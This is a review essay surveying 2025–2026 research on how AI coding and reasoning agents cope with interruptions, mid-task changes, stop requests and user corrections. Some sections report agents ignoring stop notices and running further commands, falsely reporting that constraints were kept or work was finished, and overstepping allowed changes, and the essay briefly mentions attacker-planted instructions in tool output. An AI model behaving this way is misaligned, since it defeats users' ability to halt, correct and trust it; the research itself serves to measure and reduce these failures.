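Wu and colleagues studied interruptions inside a single response. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can take several minutes on a hard problem. The researchers let a model reason without interruption and recorded how much it wrote. They then cut the reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length and inserted one of three interruptions:

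- a hard stop, which ends the reasoning and makes the model answer at once
- a request to answer faster
- an update that changes the problem

The tasks were school and competition mathematics and programming problems. The experiment needs access to a model's reasoning while the model writes it, so the main results cover three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. To create the updates, GPT-5 altered a detail in each mathematics problem and wrote a correction that restored it. In the programming problems, the updates changed or added details such as limits on the input. The researchers checked all the updates by hand. They also confirmed that models given an altered mathematics problem without the correction almost never gave the original answer, so the models weren't just recalling answers from training.

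After a hard stop, accuracy was generally higher the longer the model had reasoned. But models stopped early on hard problems often kept reasoning in the answer itself, which Wu and colleagues call leakage. This could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, models sometimes put the reasoning in code comments. A harness that cancels the whole response avoids leakage but leaves the user with no answer, so leakage mainly affects people who want the best available answer immediately.

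Asking the model to hurry worked well on easy problems. On harder ones, accuracy fell by up to 30%, largely because of what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. They count a response as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining space for text before it stops reasoning. Panic can lower accuracy even when it is rare. With Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, it happened in 3.8% of cases when the request came 30% of the way through.

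Updates reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. When the update came at the 30% point, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and returns to the original problem. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the user corrects the range to 1 to y. The model quotes the correction, notes that the original range was different, and goes back and forth between the two. In the map task, by contrast, the agent accepted the change but didn't carry it out. A harness that only checks whether the model acknowledged a message would miss both failures.

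Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences after the update, written as if by the model, in which it confirms that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics sets and narrowed the gap on competition mathematics and programming. Including the update usually took less reasoning than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming tasks, total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original amount.

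Some of the self-doubt may come from the method, because the researchers inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. When they put the update in a separate user message and kept the added sentences, models did better than with an unexplained insertion, but slightly worse than with the same sentences inside the reasoning. Real products use separate messages, so their models may show less self-doubt than the main results suggest. A harness that adds such sentences must also verify that the user wrote the update, or it could present an attacker's text as the user's.

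None of these tasks involved tools or a changing environment. Wu and colleagues expect the failures to occur in agent tasks too, but they didn't test that.

### Changes during programming tasks

*SWE-Shift* covers newer models and, unlike InterruptBench, compares runs with and without a change. Huang and colleagues save the agent's state partway through a programming task and continue from there twice, once with no change and once with a change to the task or its environment. The unchanged run shows whether the agent could have finished the original task from that point.

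| Model and harness | Success without a change | Success with a change | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |

The last column covers only the tasks an agent completed when the user changed nothing, and gives the share of them it also completed when the user made a change partway through. Even for the strongest model, that share was less than a third, so handling changes is still a weakness in the models of autumn 2026.

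However, only three of the 12 kinds of change concern what the user wants: a newly disclosed constraint, a correction, and a revised goal. Huang and colleagues publish detailed records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in six such cases. The model succeeded in three of the six when the change was left out, but in none when it was included.

The grading is also strict, and can fail a run whose result a user might have accepted. In one task on scikit-learn, a programming library, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to up-to-date information and then edited the code without consulting that source again. The code passed the original tests, but the run failed because the agent had skipped a required check and changed more than it was allowed to.

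A further experiment with five of the 17 systems suggests why outdated assumptions persist. The researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it take a fresh look at the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps added 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points to the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded both with and without the change. In four of the five systems, removing the old conversation helped most. Raising the token budget from 4 million to 16 million added at most 0.3 points.

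The old conversation may therefore be part of the problem, because it contains the plan and observations that the change has made obsolete. After a major change, a user might do better to start a new session with a short summary of what still holds, although the summary may leave out a preference the user mentioned earlier. Starting a new session is also only a partial remedy, because the systems with all three kinds of help still succeeded on no more than 17.5% of tasks.

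### Requests to stop

InterruptBench includes messages that withdraw a requirement, but none that tell the agent to stop or undo an action. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested stop requests during a routine server check. The agent ran commands to read disk use, memory and load. After its first or second command, it received a notice to stop, issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either as a message in the conversation or at the end of a command's output.

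GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, never stopped in 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check. They never mentioned the notice in the 20 runs where it was in the command output, but acknowledged it in all 20 where it was in the conversation, typically after finishing the work. In a later experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even though the notice was in the command output.

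An agent may be right to ignore a notice in command output, because attackers can plant instructions there. The notice in the conversation is closer to a user typing "stop", but Munirathinam tested that version on only two old models, and continuing a harmless check did no damage. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current models would respond to a user who urgently wants them to stop.

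A stop is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the model. Munirathinam also built a harness that scans every tool result for the notice and ends the run when it finds one. By design, it stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same simulated task. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only eight of 100. Pressing Esc is likewise safer than typing "stop" into a message queue, because a queued message waits for the current command to finish and the model can still carry on afterwards.

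An agent may still have something to repair after it stops successfully. In one *SWE-Shift* case, GPT-5.6 Sol received a cancellation after an action had affected an outside system. The tool's records showed that the agent reversed this effect, but the run still failed because the agent hadn't preserved project work it was supposed to keep.

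## Tests in which the user corrects delivered work

When a user corrects delivered work, the agent has already reported success. Most of the result is probably right, so the fix must not damage the correct parts. The user had to read the finished work to find the mistake, and can only report the mistakes they notice.

A test of such corrections must therefore check whether the agent made the requested change and whether everything that worked before still works. Software projects often have automated tests for both, so most of the evidence comes from programming.

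An early example, *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), turned three existing sets of programming problems into conversations. It hid part of each problem and had a simulated user give several kinds of feedback, to test how the kind of feedback affected the feedback's quality and how well the user could steer the model. Tests from 2026 use whole software projects, where a correction to one file can break another.

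### How SWE-Interact turns a task into a session

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, took 75 tasks with long, layered instructions from three existing programming tests. In the original tests, the agent gets the whole specification in one prompt. In the new version, only the simulated user has the specification, and the session goes as follows:

1. The user sends a short, vague request and asks for a quick plan.
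2. The user approves any reasonable plan. If the agent asks about details, the user often tells it to check the code and decide for itself.
3. The agent writes a first version, saves it to the project's history and asks for a review.
4. The user reads the saved code, picks the most important difference from the specification and asks for that one change, giving exact names or rules.
5. The agent revises its work, and the review repeats until the user finds nothing missing and approves.

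The researchers based the simulated user on a common type in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. This type is an expert who writes short, casual messages that are exact about details. The user doesn't know what the hidden tests check. Success depends on the original task's grader rather than the user's approval, so the same standard applies to both versions of the task.

These rules limit what an agent can gain by asking early. An agent that sends several unrelated questions at once gets at most one answer, and the user saves most details for the review. In *SWE-Clar*, by contrast, agents did best when they questioned the client before coding. SWE-Interact therefore shows how well an agent recovers from a misunderstanding, but provides little evidence of how well it could have prevented one.

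### One session, turn by turn

In one session, the user wants to add a feature to kcp-go, a networking library, that lets one connection carry several independent streams of data. The user describes the feature, leaves the file layout to the agent and asks for a plan. The user makes one change to the agent's plan, so that the function that creates a session can also return an error, and accepts the rest. The agent then writes the feature and asks for a review.

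The user replies that the configuration is wrong and lists the fields it should have. The agent saves a revision. Next, the user rejects the traffic counters and asks for exactly six, with specified names, that count only the data being carried. After another revision, the user objects to having two functions for opening a stream, one with a priority setting and one without, and asks for a single function that takes the priority. The user then asks for a missing function that returns a stream's ID, which must be the same at both ends of the connection. The agent adds it and saves its fifth version.

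The agent probably could not have avoided most of these complaints by reading the existing code more carefully, because the user had particular names in mind and revealed them only after seeing different ones. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the task with a "neutral" user that gives requirements when asked. This user described the whole feature at the start, made one comment on the plan and approved the first version.

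In a failed run on the same task, the agent understood the request but wrote faulty code. The counter for bytes sent stayed at zero, and streams disappeared before the program had read all their data. The simulated user can read code but not run it, so it could easily miss faults like these.

### Results compared with complete instructions

The models are from the first half of 2026. In the last two columns, the first figure is for complete instructions and the second for the session with a user.

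| Model | Success with complete instructions | Success with a user | Actions per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 / 181 | $5.09 / $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 / 425 | $2.78 / $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 / 217 | $2.55 / $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 / 144 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 54 / 175 | $2.96 / $6.10 |

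The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when they had to work through a user, at two to four times the cost. Sonnet 4.6's small drop could be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, so it never received the remaining requirements.

Revealing the requirements one at a time explains only a small part of the drop from about 50%. With the neutral user, who was cooperative, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both solved 29.3% of tasks in fewer than four exchanges on average. With the nitpicking user, played by the same model, they solved 22.7% and 25.3%. One possible reason for the rest of the drop is that the simulated user leaves out or rewords details that the grader checks.

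The agents eventually learned most of what the user wanted. A language model compared each saved version with a list of the task's goals. By this measure, the final versions from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. But these three models passed the original grader in only about a fifth to a quarter of runs, so a version can appear to cover every goal and still not work.

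Success rates also don't show how much correcting the user had to do. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 109 tasks reconstructed from real sessions. Its simulated user speaks only after the agent finishes a turn, and can stay silent. Each explicit correction counts as 1 and each softer hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax 2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. But stronger models may get more right the first time, so the correlation doesn't show that they respond better to corrections.

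### Misread, forgotten and broken requirements

An agent can misunderstand feedback, apply only part of it, or apply it and break something else. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. A run could have several labels, and the shares below are shares of all labels.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code for a requirement the agent understood | about a third | The byte counter that stayed at zero |
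| Earlier requirement forgotten | about a third | The user asked for a notice whenever a message receiver loses its place; the agent later added a way to replace receivers, but without the notice |
| Requirement misread, or a bad assumption | 14% | The agent treated a group of errors as a single error |
| Requirement the user never mentioned | 12% | A function also had to work without a list of permitted websites |
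| Working feature broken by a later revision | the remainder, about 8% | A fallback rule worked until the agent revised related settings |

Agents forgot feedback more than twice as often as they misread it. Regressions, in which a revision breaks something that worked, were the least common cause of failure. They may be undercounted because the grader runs only on the final version, so the labelling model, GPT-5.5, must infer from the history whether a feature ever worked. GPT-5.5 also labelled some of its own failures.

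*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured regressions directly by running separate tests of features that worked at the start. Its 20 programming tasks would take an expert an average of more than 1,000 minutes each. Depending on the model, 12% to 30% of single attempts broke at least one existing feature.

Letting agents see the test results and try again generally reduced this damage. GPT-5.3-Codex kept all existing features working in 87% of single attempts, 95% of tasks after a second round and 100% after a third. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95% to 90% between the second and third rounds, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell from 85% to 80%. Feng and colleagues think a third round may lead agents to change too much, but each drop is only one task out of 20.

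Vague feedback may be riskier than precise feedback. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, fix the same bug for users who gave feedback in different ways. When the user gave precise corrections, the agent removed misplaced code and finished within four turns. When the user made only broad requests, the agent fixed the bug but also rewrote a large amount of code, and ten tests that had previously passed failed. This is one bug and one weak model, but it suggests that feedback like "this still isn't right" gives an agent little guidance on what to leave alone.

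### Human guidance and automatic self-correction

Feng and colleagues also compared human help with automatic self-correction, in which the agent receives the results of the test's checks and tries again. In one version of human help, the agent got a plan without code before it started. In another, it could ask a person for advice up to three times during the work, and the person explained the next steps but refused to write code.

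| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Automatic self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human advice on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and advice | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Self-correction added 25 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38 for Opus 4.6, and either form of human help alone beat it by at most five points, or about one task in 20. Yet the paper's abstract describes the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human help as significantly higher. Extra attempts explain little of the gain. When the models made three separate attempts without feedback, at least one attempt succeeded on only 20% of tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex and 25% for Opus 4.6.

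However, self-correction had an unusual advantage because the agent saw results from the same tests that decided its score. Real users seldom have a complete set of tests for what they want. With a plan written by a person, the agent did about as well in less than half the time, not counting the time needed to write the plan. People helped before or during the task, so the experiment doesn't test human corrections of finished work.

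### What executable feedback adds

A failed test shows which expectation the work didn't meet, but not always why. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) adds the kind of information a web developer would get by opening the page and trying it. When an agent's first attempt fails, a language model writes two short programs. One opens the page in a browser, clicks on things and reads properties such as the number of items or their layout. The other checks files and servers. A reading might show, for example, that a layout setting is "wrap" when the test expects "wrap-reverse". The agent gets the raw readings and the test errors, then tries once more.

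With these readings, MiniMax M2.7 repaired 38 of 66 failed tasks (57.6%), compared with 45.1% when given only test errors. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Across all 1,000 tasks, success after two attempts rose only from 26.6% to 28.1%.

Two graduate students also inspected the pages and wrote comments in their own words. On the 80 tasks where both students and the system could see the page, the agent completed 25 with test errors alone, 28 with one student's comments, 33 with the other's, and 33 with the automatic readings. The more helpful student wrote specific remarks, such as that the right bar wasn't stacked at the bottom, while the other sometimes wrote things like "I think it's fine". The automatic readings were consistently specific, but did no better overall than the more helpful student's comments.

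Taking readings directly from the running page also leaves less room for made-up details. In an earlier version of the system, a language model turned the browser readings into a written explanation. On a calculator project, it made up a page title and server errors, and the number of tasks the agent completed on the first attempt fell from 11 of 20 to 4. Passing on the raw readings instead removed the problem.

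### When the feedback is wrong

Accurate readings can still mislead an agent. Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5, a stronger programmer than MiniMax M2.7, readings from programs that GPT-5.4 had written. GLM-5's success rate after two attempts fell from 44.5% to 37.7%. Some programs had checked the wrong address. Others had found a real symptom but pointed to the wrong cause, and the agent changed code that worked.

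The drop is within the normal variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that agents yield to mistaken feedback. A direct test would give agents false complaints about correct work and count how often they make the work worse. No such result appears to exist for long agent tasks. An agent can guard against false complaints by trying to reproduce the reported fault before it edits anything, which takes none of the user's time.

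### Questions, interruptions and corrections in one run

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining all three forms of contact. Its 101 tasks include cleaning data, configuring servers and preparing documents. Each task has one version with complete instructions and one with a scripted user, and the same grader scores both.

The scripted user's first message omits about 16 pieces of the specification on average. The user supplies them when the agent asks suitable questions, or volunteers them later. Six prepared situations also arise during the work. For example, the user might stop the agent midway to see whether it leaves the project in a usable state, change a requirement several times, give contradictory instructions, or ask whether every check passed when one has failed. At the end, the user asks for a summary with evidence.

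Each task tests only six situations, which the researchers chose from a list of 51. Only 19 tasks include a scored interruption, and only 22 include a scored need for clarification. The user makes corrections during the session and ends it by asking for a summary, so the test has no separate stage in which the agent repairs work it has declared finished.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models in three harnesses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't among them. These are four of the 33 combinations:

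| Model and harness | Success with complete instructions | Success with a user | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminus-2 | 65.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Codex | 45.5% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 58.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% |

The collaboration score exaggerates differences between models. A model gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles at least 75% of the cases correctly. A model that handled 70% of cases correctly in every type would score zero, while one that handled 80% would score 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score therefore means that it fell below 75% in most types of situation, though it may still have handled most cases correctly.

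In RealCLI, having a user made little difference to average success. In Claude Code, the 11 models completed 46.8% of tasks with a user and 47.4% with complete instructions. In SWE-Interact, by contrast, the strongest models' success rates fell by half. The two tests differ in both their tasks and their users. RealCLI's scripted user answers suitable questions during the work, while the one in SWE-Interact withholds most details until it reviews the code.

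The models followed a series of changed requirements correctly in 98.8% of cases, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%. They rarely missed the latest instruction but had much more trouble combining it with earlier ones, which fits the many forgotten requirements in SWE-Interact.

When an agent failed to keep an earlier constraint, the finished work violated it in 91.3% of cases. For some of these violations, the test also checked what the agent told the user about the constraint, and the agent passed all of those checks 53.3% of the time. The agent in InterruptBench that accepted a new starting point but reported the old travel times made the same kind of mistake. A user who reads only the agent's reply could easily miss such a mistake, so it is worth checking the finished work against the earlier requirements too after each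 correction.

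## Records of real sessions and surveys of developers

Logs of real sessions show how often agents ask questions and how often people interrupt them in ordinary use. Unlike in a controlled test, researchers studying these logs don't know which detail is missing or what the right answer is.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. For agents that customers had built on its models, it could see only separate tool calls, which it could not reliably link into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

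The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. A long task can consist of many short turns, but the hours of unsupervised work that make a wrong assumption so harmful were rare.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that Claude may still ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the rate. Complex tasks also give an agent more occasions to ask, so the higher rate doesn't show that Claude is more careful with each decision.

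Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If interruptions were independent, 40% of ten-turn sessions would include at least one interruption for the newer users, and 61% would for the experienced ones. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude work without approving each action. They did so in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions.

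Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and new users start with settings that require approval. The experienced group may also have been different from the start, since people who disliked the product presumably left long before their 750th session.

Among the company's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline may be consistent with the other trend, because it is measured per session and the models and the product improved over that period. People may step in more readily as they gain experience, but need to do so less often as agents improve.

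### Why Claude stopped and why users interrupted

Claude also sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
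| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops concerned a vague or incomplete request, the situation that LHAW and most similar tests create. The most common reason for stopping was a choice between approaches, where the user may have had no preference until Claude described the options. A simulated user with a fixed list of facts can't represent such a user very well.

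The interruptions in real sessions also differ from those in the tests. At least 31% of them (the second, third and fourth reasons) were unrelated to a gap or a change in the instructions, and only 5% changed the requirements. InterruptBench's additions and revisions resemble the largest group, in which users supplied context or corrected a mistake, but its retractions probably represent a much rarer kind of interruption.

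### What a company's own logs can establish

A company can count events in its own logs on a larger scale than any outside researcher can, and trends in those counts are informative as long as the product and its users stay much the same. But nobody can tell from the logs whether a question was necessary, because there is no run of the same task with complete instructions to compare with. Nor can they tell when the agent guessed wrong without asking and the user never noticed, because such a session looks like a successful one. So the fact that Claude asks more often than people interrupt it is no evidence that it asks often enough.

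Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, and its manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement in a tool call that had none. For customers' agents, the company reports human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and it considers these figures upper limits because of such errors. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusions. It uses them to recommend training models to ask, which it already does, and to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Nobody outside the company can check the private logs, so its counts deserve more trust than its explanations.

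A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent.

Outside researchers have had to rely on developers who share their sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from people who work on public projects and agreed to install a logging tool. By September 2026, the collection held more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine calls per prompt, which again suggests that most turns are short. Other researchers can check this data, but it covers only open-source developers who are comfortable publishing their conversations.

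Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for moments when a developer pushed back. These breakdowns became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or inaccurate reports by the agent. Because the overall rate fell, that share could have grown even if these two problems became no more common. Still, both match the controlled results, in which agents rarely asked about constraints and sometimes reported that they had kept one when they hadn't. The study would also miss faults that developers didn't notice, and false reports make faults harder to notice.

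### What developers say they want

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. About 64% lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

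The researchers sought a range of experiences rather than a representative sample. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. All 251 came through the social media posts and referrals. The main results were in the same direction in both groups, which makes it less likely that the screening produced them.

Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The reasons they gave for stepping in mostly concerned what the agent was trying to do:

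- the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (65%)
- it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%)
- it changed more than they had requested (51%)
- it was about to modify files it should not touch (35%)
- it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%)

Asked when an agent should check in, 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Others wanted it to check in when it departed from the agreed plan or used more time or tokens than expected.

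Developers often wanted check-ins about problems they had already had with agents. Among those who had stepped in over a misunderstood task, 66% wanted the agent to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the rest. For excessive time or cost, the figures were 63% and 20%. Developers chose check-ins about risky commands most often, but Wu and colleagues found no such link for them, so people may want these warnings whether or not an agent has ever alarmed them. Agents also handled risky actions badly in UnderSpecBench, acting about as often on live systems as on contained ones.

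No single threshold for asking is likely to suit everyone, since 43% of respondents did not choose ambiguous instructions. The respondents also rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. One rule for all users, such as asking more during planning, would therefore not account for most of the variation. An agent probably has to learn from each user how much questions bother them.

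Asking for approval also helps only if people read the request. In the survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who reviewed code carefully, and it was higher among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable. But if the user of the sales agent approves every email out of habit, a confirmation before sending interrupts them without catching any mistakes. Respondents who inspected line-by-line code changes were more careful about several types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. A request that shows the final recipient list may therefore work better than one that only asks for permission to send.

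Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Many also reported problems that appear in the controlled tests: 41% often saw an agent claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. These figures are respondents' own estimates of their habits over the past month or so, and may be less accurate than logs.

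### Rebuilding a user from a recorded session

Researchers can't simply replay a recorded session with a new agent, because each of the user's messages responds to something the first agent did. If the user complained that the agent had saved its changes too early, the complaint makes no sense to an agent that waited. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, therefore use language models to work out from the recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise it. The new agent starts from the same code and the same opening request. After each of its turns, the simulator continues the session in three steps:

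1. A language model judges which wishes the agent has satisfied and whether anything has happened that would prompt a new one.
2. The program updates its list of wishes. It gives up on a wish after four turns without progress.
3. A language model chooses what to raise next and writes the message in the user's style, imitating features such as length and punctuation.

In one recorded session, a user asked the agent to make a command print its help text in certain cases. A review of the new code then suggested adding a short hint to explain why the help text appears, and the user asked for that too. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest the hint, so the simulated user never asked for it. The simulated user did ask for it in another replay, where the review suggested it.

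In their user study, the researchers count a message as pushback if it corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it before it has finished, redirects it because of something it did, or asks a question that casts doubt on its choice. They don't count messages that answer the agent's question, give it the next step, or add information it could not have had. Anthropic's largest group of interruptions combines missing context with corrections, so it can't show how many of those interruptions a better agent would have avoided.

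### How closely simulated users match real ones

Kim and colleagues compared four user simulators on 89 recorded sessions that all contained some pushback. In the first test, each simulator wrote the user's next message, and a language model rated how similar it was to the real one in content and style. In the second test, they ran each session with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. If a simulated user reacts as the real person would, the agent told to avoid those actions should do better.

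| Simulator | Similarity, one message (0–100) | Similarity, three messages in a row | How often the more considerate agent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given only a list of goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| Based on SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

Only the last win rate is clearly better than chance. With the other simulators, a researcher could hardly tell an agent that repeats known mistakes from one that avoids them. The researchers used a slightly modified version of SWE-Interact, with a different list of requirements and no access to the code. Even SWE-WhatIf's similarity score corresponds to only about 3.1 on the original scale of 1 to 5, though a perfect score may be unrealistic because real people might not write the same message twice.

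Kim and colleagues decide which agent won by multiplying the percentage of goals each agent met by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1), not counting the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals, and the real user sent five messages but the simulated one sends seven, the score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. This treats every extra message as a burden, so an agent that prevents a mistake by asking two good questions in separate turns loses as much as one that needs two corrections. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent asks well.

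In the user study, 16 people each supplied one of their own sessions, predicted how three named agents would rank, and then ranked the same agents by reading replays that hid their names. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. These numbers are close to what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so if the predictions had been unrelated to the final rankings, about 13 people would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. Either people know little about which agent suits them, or three turns of a replay are too few to tell.

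Participants said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Thirteen of the 16 participants agreed that their simulated selves asked for things and reacted as they would. These results are encouraging, but only six participants' replays started from a message in which the person had pushed back, so the study includes few of the disagreements that are hardest to imitate.

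### More patient, clearer and better informed

Most simulated users in controlled tests, including LHAW's, are more patient than real people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user reads every tool call and result, while a real user may only skim them. Three of their participants also found that the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have dropped. In one case, it kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

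They are often clearer, too. Five participants found their simulated selves too formal or too wordy. The researchers also had a language model look for errors in the replays, after checking its labels against human ones. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind:

| Simulator | Asked for something too early | Asked for extra work | Failed to step in | Left out a request |
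|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only a list of goals | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| Based on SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A simulator given only a list of goals tends to state them all at the start, which gives the agent better instructions than the real user did. Other errors can make the agent's job harder. All four simulators often demanded work that the person never wanted, and the one from SWE-Together usually let the agent carry on where the person had stepped in. HiL-Bench's ask tool is also stricter than most people would be. So a low score in one of these tests could reflect an unhelpful simulated user as much as a poor agent.

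Simulated users are better informed than real ones because they usually know exactly what they want from the start. In the recorded sessions, 291 of the 491 wishes depended on something else happening first. Most of these only required an earlier wish to be satisfied, but some arose from a failed test or something the agent had told the user.

Such wishes may affect which agent looks best. Kim and colleagues ran five models on 58 of the sessions. GPT-6 Sol scored highest, at 86.3, on sessions where no wish depended on such an event, but it scored only 63.2 on the other 23, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.0 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 89.2. Each model attempted each task only once, so the result is suggestive at best. But if the pattern holds up, a test whose user knows everything in advance could favour the wrong agent.

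SWE-WhatIf's overall ranking agreed better than SWE-Together's with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. But five models give only ten pairs to compare, and SWE-WhatIf reversed one pair while SWE-Together reversed two. Kim and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers, *Lost in simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real gap*, as evidence that simulated users can differ from real ones in how they interact and where they fail. It is therefore safer to compare agents facing the same simulated user than to claim how often an agent would succeed with real people, though even those comparisons can depend on the simulator.

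### The user's control over the work

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that researchers concentrate on what agents can finish alone. A score such as pass@3 shows only success or failure, not how the user and the agent came to understand each other or failed to. They want researchers to also measure how well users can steer an agent, check its results, and benefit from its experience in earlier sessions.

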